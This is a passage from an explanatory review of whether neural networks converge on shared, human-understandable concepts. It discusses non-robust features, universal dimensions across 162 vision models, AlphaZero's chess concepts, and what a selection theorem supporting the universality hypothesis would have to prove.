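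A simplified model shows why a network would use such features. Suppose an image consists of two measurements. In one class, the first measurement averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the other class, the averages are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. Both measurements separate the classes equally well, so the best classifier uses both and gives the second ten times as much weight per unit. But a shift of 0.2 in the second measurement would make a typical member of one class look like a typical member of the other, while the first would have to shift by 2. The second measurement is as useful for classification as the first, and it is fragile only by a human standard of what counts as a small change.

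Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, makes the network rely less on such measurements. Ilyas and colleagues passed on some of the resulting robustness through the data alone. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity as the photograph in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The adjusted images kept mainly the features that this network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well. When they used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one to adjust the images, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

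Later papers limit the scope of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether a network can learn good representations from non-robust features alone, as it should if they are as useful as natural ones. They were much less useful in self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels. They may therefore be shortcuts that suit particular kinds of training, shared among classifiers but not among all vision networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs, citing adversarial examples that were designed not to transfer between networks and from which a new network could not learn to classify well. So an image that fools a network does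 not by itself reveal a hidden feature.

Even so, the fixed-rule experiment shows that a feature can be predictive and learnable by several architectures even though people can't see it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. A method that produces only explanations people can understand would leave out part of what such a network does. They argue that making networks both robust and interpretable requires building human assumptions into training.

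### What recurs across 162 vision models

Non-robust features show that networks can share features that people can't understand, but not how common this is. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for the features that recur most often across models and asked people what those features were. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The models included convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, trained on many different tasks and datasets.

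For each model, they used the activity in the second-to-last layer to give every pair of photographs a similarity between 0 and 1. They then looked for 50 dimensions that could reproduce these similarities. Each photograph gets a score of zero or more on each dimension. Multiplying two photographs' scores on each dimension and adding up the results gives approximately their similarity. If one dimension corresponds to animals, for example, photographs of a dog and a cat both score highly on it, which adds to their similarity. Because no score is negative, a dimension can never reduce similarity, which tends to make the dimensions easier to interpret.

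To measure how often a dimension recurs, they paired the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the best total match. They measured the match between two dimensions by the squared cosine similarity of their scores across all the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A universality near 1 would mean that nearly every model has that dimension.

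The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, well below the score of about 0.84 that repeated runs on the same model typically gave. Universality is therefore a matter of degree in these results, with no separate group of features that every model shares. Most models had both widely shared and idiosyncratic dimensions. The ranking of models by average universality changed little when Mahner and colleagues used another collection of photographs or left out whole families of models.

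They then asked online participants to label 1,059 representative dimensions. Participants looked at each dimension's 64 highest-scoring photographs and judged whether they shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The label was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal, and 80% of the most universal had a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, but other tests supported the pattern. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in scores was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth about 71% was between photographs of the same kind.

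Models with more universal dimensions also matched biological vision better. A model's average universality had a correlation of 0.76 with how well it predicted which of three objects people picked as the odd one out. The correlation was 0.74 for predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half, the more universal half predicted both better. The difference was modest for the odd-one-out choices, where the more universal half predicted 42% correctly and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

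These correlations do not show that networks understand images as people do. A dimension's universality had almost no correlation with its importance, measured by how much removing it worsened the reconstruction of the model's similarities. The dimensions that people could not label therefore contributed about as much as those they could. A researcher who catalogued only the shared dimensions that people can understand would leave out much of what the model represents.

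A label may also describe the photographs instead of what the network detects in them. Suppose a dimension responds to a pattern of pixels that people cannot see but that usually occurs in photographs of dogs. Its top 64 photographs would all show dogs, and the raters would call it a dog dimension. Researchers can't rule this out with ordinary photographs, because the dog and the pattern appear together. They would have to alter the pattern and leave the dog unchanged, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

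The study does not clearly explain why some dimensions recur. Universality had almost no correlation with a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet, which does not fit well with the idea that models generally agree more as they become more capable. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single feature of design or training accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to support this firmly. Among ten self-supervised models, for example, those trained with contrastive methods, which teach a model to tell images apart, had much higher universality than the others, but the difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The training task clearly mattered in one group of 23 networks with the same design and training images. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simpler two-dimensional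 image tasks had the fewest. In another group, a model trained only on faces scored about half as high as models trained on varied objects.

Nine of the models also had a version trained further to match human similarity judgements, and this training raised universality in eight of them. It also improved their predictions of human choices and macaque activity. This is some evidence that making a model more human-like can make it more like other models. It doesn't follow that making models agree would make them more human-like. Several networks could come to agree more closely by sharing non-robust features, for example, without becoming any easier to understand.

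### Chess concepts that people did not have

A person may fail to recognise a concept only because nobody has taught it to them. Chess is a good test of this, because people have studied it for centuries and the best programs now play far better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without any human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, began with concepts that people already had, such as king safety, threats and the ability to capture the opponent's queen. They used rules to compute a value for each concept, many of them from the chess engine Stockfish. They then trained probes, which are simple models, to predict each value from a weighted sum of AlphaZero's internal activity. Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 training steps. AlphaZero's relative values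 for the pieces also settled close to those that human players use.

A successful probe shows that the information is available in the network, but not that the network uses it. When McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activity into factors without using human concepts, most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained. As training improved the network, one human concept, Stockfish's measure of threats, first became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activity, then harder.

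AlphaZero also reached its knowledge of openings by a different route from people. Human players at first mostly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares forward, and gradually adopted alternatives. AlphaZero began by trying all moves about equally and then narrowed its choices. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In one well-known position, players today consider two replies about equally good. Two of four runs preferred one reply and two preferred the other, with each run giving the reply it preferred a probability between 86% and 93%.

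Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it by a direction v in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find candidates, they used the search that AlphaZero carries out before a move, in which it explores many possible continuations. They compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. If z⁺ is the activity at a given step of the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity at the same step of a worse one, the direction had to satisfy

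v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few neurons. The result is a direction along which AlphaZero's chosen plan scores at least as high as the alternatives throughout. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

They drew the candidates from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and applied two filters. The first was for concepts that could be taught to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second was for novelty.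 They kept a concept only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions taken from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move:

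| Grandmaster | Before seeing the solutions | On new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. The usual calculation across 13 concepts with this pattern of gains and losses would give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably less certain than reported.

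In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This small difference let AlphaZero sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. Each idea was familiar on its own, but the combination went against ordinary principles of play. The grandmasters described some of the moves as new or unnatural, but could follow the plans after seeing them.

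Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because the solutions encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The study used random positions as a comparison to rule out such general learning in the student network, but not in the grandmasters. The filters also selected concepts that were relatively easy to teach, and nobody tested the rejected ones on people.

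The study suggests that people can come to understand a concept that nobody has yet. It doesn't show that such a concept is universal, since all the concepts came from AlphaZero. People may also be able to use a concept without being able to explain it, as the researchers themselves found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common.

### Agreement about the world or about human data

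Unlike AlphaZero, most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs, labels and text that people had produced, which may explain some of their agreement. If a vision model and a language model both have a concept of a car, one reason may be that people photograph and describe cars as distinct things. Common Crawl (a huge copy of public web pages), Wikipedia and ImageNet all draw on what people have put on the internet, so they aren't independent samples of the world. Networks also tend to learn simple, smooth solutions, which could produce some agreement regardless of what the world is like.

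Researchers may also bias the evidence, because they readily notice and report features they recognise, such as curve detectors, and can easily set aside neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A collection of recognisable features can therefore make networks look more like each other, and more like people, than they are.

A defender of universality can reply that these problems come from narrow training data. A model trained only on ImageNet will learn the concepts that suit ImageNet. But as developers add satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and other kinds of data, the peculiarities of each source should matter less, and capable systems should converge on the structure of the world.

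One answer from sceptics is that combining datasets broadens their coverage but still includes only what people have chosen to measure or been able to measure. Engineers choose a satellite's resolution and the regions it covers, doctors scan what is relevant to human medicine, and protein data depend on what current techniques can observe.

The other answer comes from physics, where theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly. Ray optics, for example, treats light as travelling along lines and predicts infinite brightness where the rays bunch together. Wave optics avoids this infinity, but explaining the bright patterns that appear there takes ideas from both theories and further mathematics. Adding data from more scales might therefore give a learner several sets of concepts, each useful in its own range, instead of one unified set. Sceptics who make this argument still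 accept that convergence may be broad and useful at the scales that matter to people.

The argument from physics counts against a single unified model of reality, which the Platonic hypothesis predicts. It is less of a problem for the universality hypothesis, because different systems could learn the same patchwork of models. Physicists already use both ray and wave optics, and a capable machine might also find both useful. The argument about human selection is harder to answer. It means that agreement among models trained on human data can't show how much the world contributed to that agreement, though it doesn't imply that cars exist only in human descriptions.

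Evidence from systems that did not learn from human data is more informative. AlphaZero learned without any human games, yet its piece values came close to human ones, so copying can't explain the match. People invented the rules of chess, but those rules, not the records of human play, make a queen worth more than a knight. The evidence from macaques helps for a similar reason, since macaques do not label photographs or write about cars. In both cases, though, people still influenced which inputs were used for testing. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from human games, and the macaques saw photographs of objects that people had chosen. A stronger test would compare systems that learned from different sensors, simulations or experiments of their own, and would test them on inputs that nobody had selected for containing familiar things.

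The source of the agreement between models' features and human concepts matters for AI alignment because it determines how long the agreement is likely to last. If human concepts follow from the structure of the world, future systems should keep finding them however they learn. If models get these concepts mainly from human data, systems that learn more from simulation or self-play may move away from them. Tests on today's models could give the same results in either case.

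### Intelligibility as a conjecture

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben (2023) questions the common assumption that a network must form human concepts to perform complex tasks. He concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, and that the evidence is against human concepts residing in individual neurons. The non-robust features support the first conclusion, because they let a network classify photographs without the visual features that people use. A network's success on a human task therefore doesn't show that it has the human concept.

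Interpretability researchers have to assume that they can understand a good deal of what they find. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. It is a conjecture that, roughly, people can come to understand the explanations that neural networks contain. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal causes, can succeed only if the conjecture is true.

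The conjecture is more plausible if people are allowed more effort to understand a feature. If they have to recognise it from a set of example photographs, many of the dimensions in the 162 models fail. If they can study worked examples first, the grandmasters' results are more encouraging, although they were among the best players in the world. People may need new instruments or new mathematics to understand some features, and others may remain too complicated to describe usefully. A proof that all networks learn the same features would not show that people can understand them.

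## What is a selection theorem, and why look to one for support?

A selection theorem proves that the systems produced by a given selection process, in a given class of environments, will have a given property. The process might be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market that enriches some traders and bankrupts others. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) introduced the term as part of a programme for understanding agents, or systems that act to achieve goals. For the universality hypothesis, the process would be training, the environments would be kinds of data, and the property would be the use of certain abstractions.

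Comparing existing networks does not show whether they agree because of the world, the human data they learned from, or how they learn. Proving a selection theorem requires stating its conditions, which would show how much of each is enough to produce the agreement.

### A betting rule as a selection theorem

One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a bettor has a 60% chance of winning each round and wins or loses the amount staked. If the bettor always stakes a fraction f of current wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run about 60% of rounds are wins, so the average growth factor per round approaches

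(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4.

This is largest when f is 0.2. Bolder bettors win more when they win, but their losses do more damage:

| Share of wealth staked | Long-run change per round | £100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | £450 |
| 20% | +2.0% | £749 |
| 40% | −0.2% | £78 |
| 50% | −3.3% | £3 |

If everyone bets on the same coin tosses, the bettors who stake closest to 20% of their wealth each time eventually hold nearly all the wealth. Here the selection process is the compounding of gains and losses, the environment is a long series of these bets, and the property is staking about 20%.

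Which behaviour wins depends on how long the selection lasts and on whether the competitors face the same random outcomes. Suppose instead that each bettor has a separate coin, and that a million of them stake everything they have for ten rounds. Only about 6,000 avoid ruin, but each of those has 1,024 times the starting amount, so the group has about 6.2 times what it began with. A million Kelly bettors would have only about 1.5 times their starting total. By the fortieth round, however, all the bettors who staked everything would almost certainly be ruined.

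### What the bettor is like inside

The Kelly result concerns behaviour. One bettor might follow the rule by calculating the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Another might simply have memorised "stake a fifth". A third might wrongly believe that the chance of winning is 70%, calculate a stake of 40%, and then halve it out of caution. All three stake 20% and do equally well. The selection process doesn't require a bettor to represent the chance of winning, let alone correctly.

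In a more varied environment, where the chance changed every round and a screen displayed it, the best stake would change too, so something inside a successful bettor would have to vary with the chance. Theorems about world models develop this idea. But two successful bettors could still encode the chance in quite different ways.

Wentworth wanted theorems about what he calls the type signature of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of data goes in and what kind comes out. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature because each turns a number into a number. Wentworth uses the term more broadly for agents, to cover what an agent's parts are, what passes between them and the environment, and how this abstract description maps onto the physical system. For InceptionV1's dog detector, a full type signature would include the features for left-facing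 and right-facing heads, the connections between them, and the neurons that encode them. A single theorem usually assumes some of this and derives the rest.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (adamk, 2022) illustrates the idea with two floor-cleaning robots. The first prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers an unpolished one, so it gets stuck applying and removing polish. It also treats its camera image as the room itself, so if someone holds a photograph of another room up to the camera, it behaves as if it were in that room. The second has stable preferences, and it remembers its surroundings, so it tries to look past the photograph. An engineer who keeps the better prototype each time will end up with robots built more like the second.

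In this story, selection for performance affects internal structure only because the environment exposes the first robot's flaws. A program that plays Pac-Man can safely treat the screen as the whole state of the game, because the screen shows all the information it needs.

### The argument from shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, makes an informal argument of the same kind. Computation uses resources in any physical system, so learners benefit from short descriptions. Describing an apple atom by atom would take roughly 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are enough for many purposes. Almost anything that models the physical world, whether an animal brain or a program that compresses video, should therefore treat an apple as an object. Arithmetic saves work in the same way, since someone who knows that 3 + 2 =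 5 doesn't need to learn it separately for sheep and for coins.

Learners also differ in how much of their environment they share, and on the post's account, those that share less should have fewer abstractions in common. The post predicts that aliens with the same physics as us would discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they also lived at our scale of metres, seconds and kilograms, they would probably have categories like liquids, containers and tools. If they studied Earth or learned from human data, they might have the concepts of chairs, money and promises too.

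The post distinguishes this from the claim that abstractions belong to the structure of the world, since similar learners might converge because of what they have in common. One reader replied that these are two aspects of the same phenomenon, since wings could evolve repeatedly only because physical laws determine what can fly. That is a fair point about wings, but physicists can state the laws of flight without mentioning birds or bats, and nobody has a comparable account of the facts that would lead a learner to a concept such as "chair".

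Another commenter objected that grouping similar things together, one of the post's examples of compression, depends on how similarity is measured. Two nearly identical greys, one with a trace of red and the other with a trace of blue, are close together when compared by their amounts of red, green and blue light, but far apart when compared by hue. A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. The objector replied that nobody had yet shown that information theory singles out a privileged set of concepts.

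The argument makes some convergence plausible, but it doesn't establish which abstractions learners would converge on. To turn it into a theorem, someone would have to specify what the learners must predict and how heavily longer descriptions are penalized, then prove which abstractions the learners would retain.

### Carrying a finding from one network to another

Wentworth expected selection theorems to be most useful for understanding human values, but he also proposed using them in interpretability. When a new network appears, researchers have to redo much of their earlier work, especially if its architecture is also new. A selection theorem might let them reuse what they have learned.

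Researchers would start with a structure they understand in one network, such as a circuit that detects curves. A selection theorem would let them infer which feature of the training data caused it, perhaps the smooth outlines of objects. They would then use that feature to infer the corresponding structure in another network, even one with a different architecture.

Inferring from a circuit which feature of the data produced it takes more than an ordinary selection theorem. A proof that smooth outlines lead to curve detectors doesn't show that a given curve detector came from outlines, since something else in the photographs, such as a repeated texture, might produce the same circuit. Researchers would also need to prove that no other feature of the data could have produced it.

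They would also need a mathematical description of the structure in the data. One reader pointed out that finding this structure is the hard problem people use neural networks to solve. Wentworth agreed that the plan required a whole theory of which structures an environment contains, and said this was why he had started with abstraction. He also acknowledged that the theorems did not yet exist.

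### What a proof would add to measurements

Measurements cover only the networks that researchers have tested. Quanta Magazine reports that early studies, mostly of vision models, found more similar representations in more powerful models. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. The trend alone gives no way to predict whether it will continue in future systems, and Koepke and colleagues found that, on some measures, similarity levels off among newer language models.

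A theorem can cover systems that nobody has built. DragonGod, a LessWrong user who reviewed Wentworth's post, compares selection theorems to a result about sorting. Five items can be in 120 different orders. Six comparisons with two possible outcomes each can distinguish at most 64 orders, so any method that sorts five items by comparing two at a time, including methods nobody has thought of, needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case.

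The proof's assumptions also show where the limit might not apply. For example, a teacher can sort exam papers without comparing any two of them, by putting each one in a pigeonhole numbered with its mark. Similarly, suppose a theorem about human-like visual concepts assumed that a network examines each image at several resolutions. If engineers dropped that design, researchers would know to check whether the concepts were still there. The theorem would not show that they had disappeared, because the new design might produce them for another reason. Proving that the change removes them would require a counterexample or a separate theorem.

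The other benefit is that a selection theorem could help researchers find a representation inside a network. If a theorem established only that a network tracks temperature somewhere, researchers would still have to search every layer and direction. A theorem that also established how the network encodes temperature would narrow the search.

Wentworth expected measurements to help produce the theorems. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, he imagines an instrument that takes in a trained network and lists the natural summaries it uses. He compares it to a thermometer, which is useful because it gives each object a single number, and comparing two objects' numbers predicts which will warm up when they touch. The list would be similarly useful if two networks with the same list could accurately predict the same things on new data. He thought such an instrument would largely settle by experiment whether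 different systems converge, and that proofs would soon follow.

### Can researchers match networks directly?

An alternative to proving a theorem is to search two networks for parts with the same wiring. Wentworth dismissed this as hopeless because the problem is NP-complete in general, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly. There are about 10³⁰ ways to match ten neurons in one network with ten of the 1,000 neurons in another.

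Researchers can avoid most of this search by comparing activity instead of wiring. Two networks of 1,000 neurons have only a million pairs to compare, and standard algorithms can quickly find the best one-to-one pairing. Li and colleagues paired units this way in 2015. One of Wentworth's readers later suggested much the same method, and Wentworth replied that individual neurons might be the wrong thing to compare, because networks also store information in directions across many neurons.

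Later work supports both of them. Mahner and colleagues paired dimensions across 162 vision models, so direct matching isn't hopeless. But few individual neurons matched across the GPT-2 models, and sparse autoencoders find different features on different runs. Computing a match is easier than choosing what to match or establishing that two features with similar activity are the same. A theorem that identified the right units would help.

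Wentworth also planned to compare networks directly by testing whether small changes to the training data would affect two networks' weights in corresponding ways. When he tried this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a few images that it got wrong or only just got right dominated the results.

Wentworth had more success with networks that generate images. For each network, he worked out which small changes to an image it could make when its input numbers were adjusted. When two networks produced nearly the same image, the possible changes were roughly the same for both. He described this as "rough heuristic testing". A commenter pointed out that such methods can't distinguish networks that behave the same on the data but differ greatly inside.

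### Objections to the programme

A commenter on *The Pragmascope Idea*, apparently the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, argued that Wentworth had not shown that abstraction, as he defines it, is crucial for learning. The commenter wanted a result from learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. The result would show that a reasonable number of examples is enough to learn models built from Wentworth's abstractions, but would not be enough if any essential part of his definition were removed.

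Wentworth replied that the question should instead be whether his kind of abstraction is useful to a wide variety of systems, and he accepted that nobody had settled this. Different systems may not converge on a class of models even if it is easy to learn, and many may converge on part of a class that is too hard to learn in general. The commenter then asked how to state Wentworth's question rigorously for a particular learning algorithm, and the exchange ended without an answer.

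A selection theorem about trained networks has to account for learning, although Wentworth is right that learnability doesn't imply convergence. In the betting example, the best stake is 20%, but a bettor who doesn't know the odds has to estimate them. If bettors base their estimate on the share of wins in ten tosses, about 38% will see at least seven wins, stake 40% or more, and lose money in the long run. A proof about the best possible system therefore may not describe the systems that learning produces from limited data.

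DragonGod objects that "agent" is too narrow a term. Language models that have learned only to predict text are powerful, but they don't fit the usual picture of an agent with goals. Theorems about agents can also assume too much. For example, coherence theorems show that certain consistent decision-makers act as if they maximise expected utility, but the theorems assume preferences that are complete and don't change over time, conditions that people don't satisfy well. DragonGod would instead study "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces, and would look for theorems that go from the objective to the artifact's properties and from the artifact back to the objective.

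Wentworth did not reply to this review, though elsewhere in the discussion he agreed that existing coherence theorems make assumptions that are too strong for people. The universality hypothesis needs the broader term because an image classifier has concepts but hardly counts as an agent. Wentworth's plan for interpretability already fits the broader term, since a theorem can be about a curve detector whether or not the network has goals. But a theorem about everything optimisation can produce has to rely on fewer assumptions, so it may prove less.

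Another reviewer, Thomas Kwa, valued the idea but had seen little research on selection theorems in the roughly two years after Wentworth's post, and suggested that the problem might be too hard for the field at that stage. LessWrong's index page, *Selection Theorems*, gives some support to this. Of the 20 posts it lists, 13 date from 2021 or 2022, and four of the seven later ones explain just two results, one about causal world models and the other the internal model principle.

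The index is a poor count of selection theorems, however, because researchers can prove one without using the name. For example, Linda Linsefors described a paper she wrote with three co-authors on how learning algorithms behave when outcomes depend on their policy as well as their actions. Wentworth replied that it was "definitely a selection theorem".

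## What would a selection theorem have to show?

In March 2023, Lang, Jenner and Chan wrote that no selection theorem yet implied any form of the universality hypothesis. They also noted that the mathematics of natural abstractions defined a single body of shared information without dividing it into separate concepts, so no result showed that the abstractions form a discrete set. Nor had anyone proved that this body of information is small. Wentworth replied in the comments that he basically agreed, and conceded that he had been a bit overexcited when he earlier called the claim that it is small "basically proven".

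To judge whether later theorems have changed this, one needs a standard for what they must prove.

### A template for the theorem

A theorem that supported the hypothesis for machines and people alike could take the following form. For every training set-up in a class C, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained system has for each concept k in a set K an internal variable that it uses, and a map of bounded cost recovers k from that variable with an error of at most ε. The set K holds concepts that people have or can learn. In symbols, for every set-up in C,

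Pr[for every k in K there are z in U and g with cost(g) ≤ B and error(g(z), k) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

A set-up consists of an architecture, data, an objective and a training procedure. The probability covers whatever varies between runs, such as the random starting weights. U is the set of internal variables that the trained system uses, and z is one of them. The map g translates z into k, and B is the limit on the resources g can use.

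For the rotating gear, K might contain speed and temperature, and C might contain every sufficiently large network that learns to predict the gear's effects on its surroundings. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training runs would produce a network with both concepts. Two independent runs would both do so with probability at least 0.90, and their readings of the speed would then differ by at most 2ε. Networks that agree with people therefore also agree with each other, but networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people.

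The template is stronger than the hypothesis as Lang, Jenner and Chan word it, because it requires every system to have every concept in K, while their wording requires each system to learn only some of the natural abstractions. It is also weaker, because it allows a system to have any number of alien concepts besides those in K. To exclude them, a theorem would also have to show that every variable the system uses translates easily into something on a fixed list.

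Shi and colleagues provide the closest formal precedent. They specify how each of two models learns, including its data, objective and training procedure, and call agreement between the independently trained models reliable if it occurs with probability at least 1 − δ. Their definition compares how the models arrange the same inputs. It doesn't involve people or require either model to use what the two share.

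The template's clauses give six requirements. Both the template and the list are original to this reference, not standard in the field.

- Scope: C covers the different kinds of system that the hypothesis is about.
- Selection: training produces systems with the stated property, with high probability.
- Use: the system's outputs depend on the variable in the right way.
- Individuation: each variable corresponds to one concept on a list fixed in advance, not to an arbitrary mixture.
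- Translation: someone can recover the concept from the variable at a reasonable cost.
- Human match: people have the concepts or can learn them.

A theorem can meet any five of these and still fail to support the hypothesis.

### Scope and selection

Suppose engineers build a network with a narrow layer of two neurons. They train one neuron to output the gear's speed and the other to output its temperature, and the rest of the network receives only those two numbers. Someone might well prove that nearly every training run produces a network that uses two separate, readable and familiar concepts. This theorem would meet every requirement except scope. Because the engineers supplied the concepts, it would be no evidence that other networks learn them without labels. To support the hypothesis, C has to include set-ups that differ in architecture, objective and data source, most of which do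 not provide the concepts as labels.

A result can also fail just outside the class it covers. Using a simplified model of two learners with different contrastive objectives, Shi and colleagues proved that as the training data grow, the learners come to rank the distances between inputs in the same order. In simulations with eight test inputs, 94 of 96 pairs did so after about 17 billion examples each. They then trained ordinary networks with the same two objectives on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs disagreed even about which inputs were nearest neighbours. The networks fell outside the theorem's assumptions and also saw far fewer examples, so either difference could explain the failure. A guarantee about unlimited data is of little practical use without an estimate of how much data is enough.

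A selection theorem has to describe the network that training finds, rather than the best possible network. A proof might show that, for every set-up in a broad class, at least one network with the lowest possible error has separate variables for speed and temperature. Training could still find another network that has the same error but lacks those separate variables.

Shi and colleagues examined this problem in linear autoencoders, which compress an input into a few weighted sums and then reconstruct it from them. Many settings of the weights reconstruct the input equally well, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. With plain gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or nearest neighbours at any sample size, and none of 500 pairs agreed in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay,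 a penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. A selection theorem therefore has to specify the training procedure or prove that it makes no difference.

### Information that a network has but does not use

Suppose a network predicts how far a belt driven by the gear will travel, which depends only on the gear's speed. Its early layers might copy the temperature reading, and its last layer might give that reading a weight of zero. A researcher could then read the exact temperature from a single neuron. This might be true of nearly every run and every architecture in a broad class, and temperature is a familiar concept. The example fails only the requirement of use, because overwriting the neuron with another number would not change the network's predictions.

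Without that requirement, the theorem would be too easy to prove. If a layer loses no information about its input, one can in principle recover the entire input from it. Even an untrained network with random weights can have such a layer, so the result would reflect what was in the input rather than what the network had learned.

To show that the network uses a variable, a theorem has to cover interventions on it. If a researcher sets the speed variable to the value it would have for a gear turning twice as fast, the network should predict that the belt will travel twice as far. Showing that the variable affects the output in some way would not be enough, because the network might be using it for something else.

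### A mixture of speed and temperature

The gear example from Lang, Jenner and Chan shows why individuation is a separate requirement. Suppose every network in C tracks only a mixture aω + bT of the gear's speed ω and temperature T, where a and b vary from run to run. Nobody can recover either quantity from the mixture alone. For example, when a = b = 1, a speed of 10 and a temperature of 20 give 30, and so do a speed of 20 and a temperature of 10.

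A theorem about these networks could still meet the other five requirements. Training would reliably produce a mixture in many kinds of network, the networks would use it, and anyone who learned a and b could understand it as a sum of two familiar quantities. But each run would have its own concept. The template avoids this by fixing K first and requiring every network to have the concepts in it, whereas the weaker theorem allows the concept to be chosen after looking at the network.

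A network can also mix its variables without losing any information. Suppose one network stores ω and T, while another stores u = ω + T and v = ω − T. If the correct output is 3ω + T, the first network gives ω and T weights of 3 and 1, and the second gives u and v weights of 2 and 1. For a speed of 10 and a temperature of 20, both produce 50, and their outputs match for every other gear. Shi and colleagues describe the general case. In any model whose last step is a weighted sum, one can remix the representation with any invertible linear map and undo the change in the final weights.

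So good predictions alone cannot make speed and temperature the network's units, however much data there is. Something else has to single them out, such as the architecture, a training penalty or the structure of the data.

Researchers who have gears with known speeds can still learn that ω = (u + v)/2 and easily read the speed from the second network. The remixing is a problem mainly for those who hope to discover a network's concepts by inspecting its parts.

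### A perfect copy that nobody can read

For translation, Lang, Jenner and Chan give the extreme example of a one-way permutation, a rule that rearranges a set of values without merging any two and is easy to apply but infeasible to reverse. Raising 2 to each power from 1 to 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 11, for example, turns the numbers 1 to 10 into 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Anyone can reverse this rule by looking up the list, but with a suitable prime hundreds of digits long in place of 11, nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer.

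The scrambled value carries the same information as an exact copy, because each determines the original completely. A network could use it to check whether two gears have the same design, by comparing their scrambled descriptions, which match only if the designs do. Websites store passwords in a similar form so that they can check a password without keeping a readable copy. A theorem might establish that every network in C has such a variable for a gear's design, a concept that people understand. But a researcher who found the variable couldn't work out the design from it, unless there were few enough possible designs to scramble each one and compare.

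Lang, Jenner and Chan argue that when people say systems learn the same abstractions, they mean that translating between them is fairly easy. Information theory alone cannot express this, although versions that account for limited computation might help. Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism and said he had mainly been working on it for the past month.

The limit B on the map's computation should be well below the amount needed to compute the concept directly from the input. Otherwise, the map could be a large network that calculates the gear's speed from a raw copy of the sensor readings, and the theorem would attribute the map's computation to the original network.

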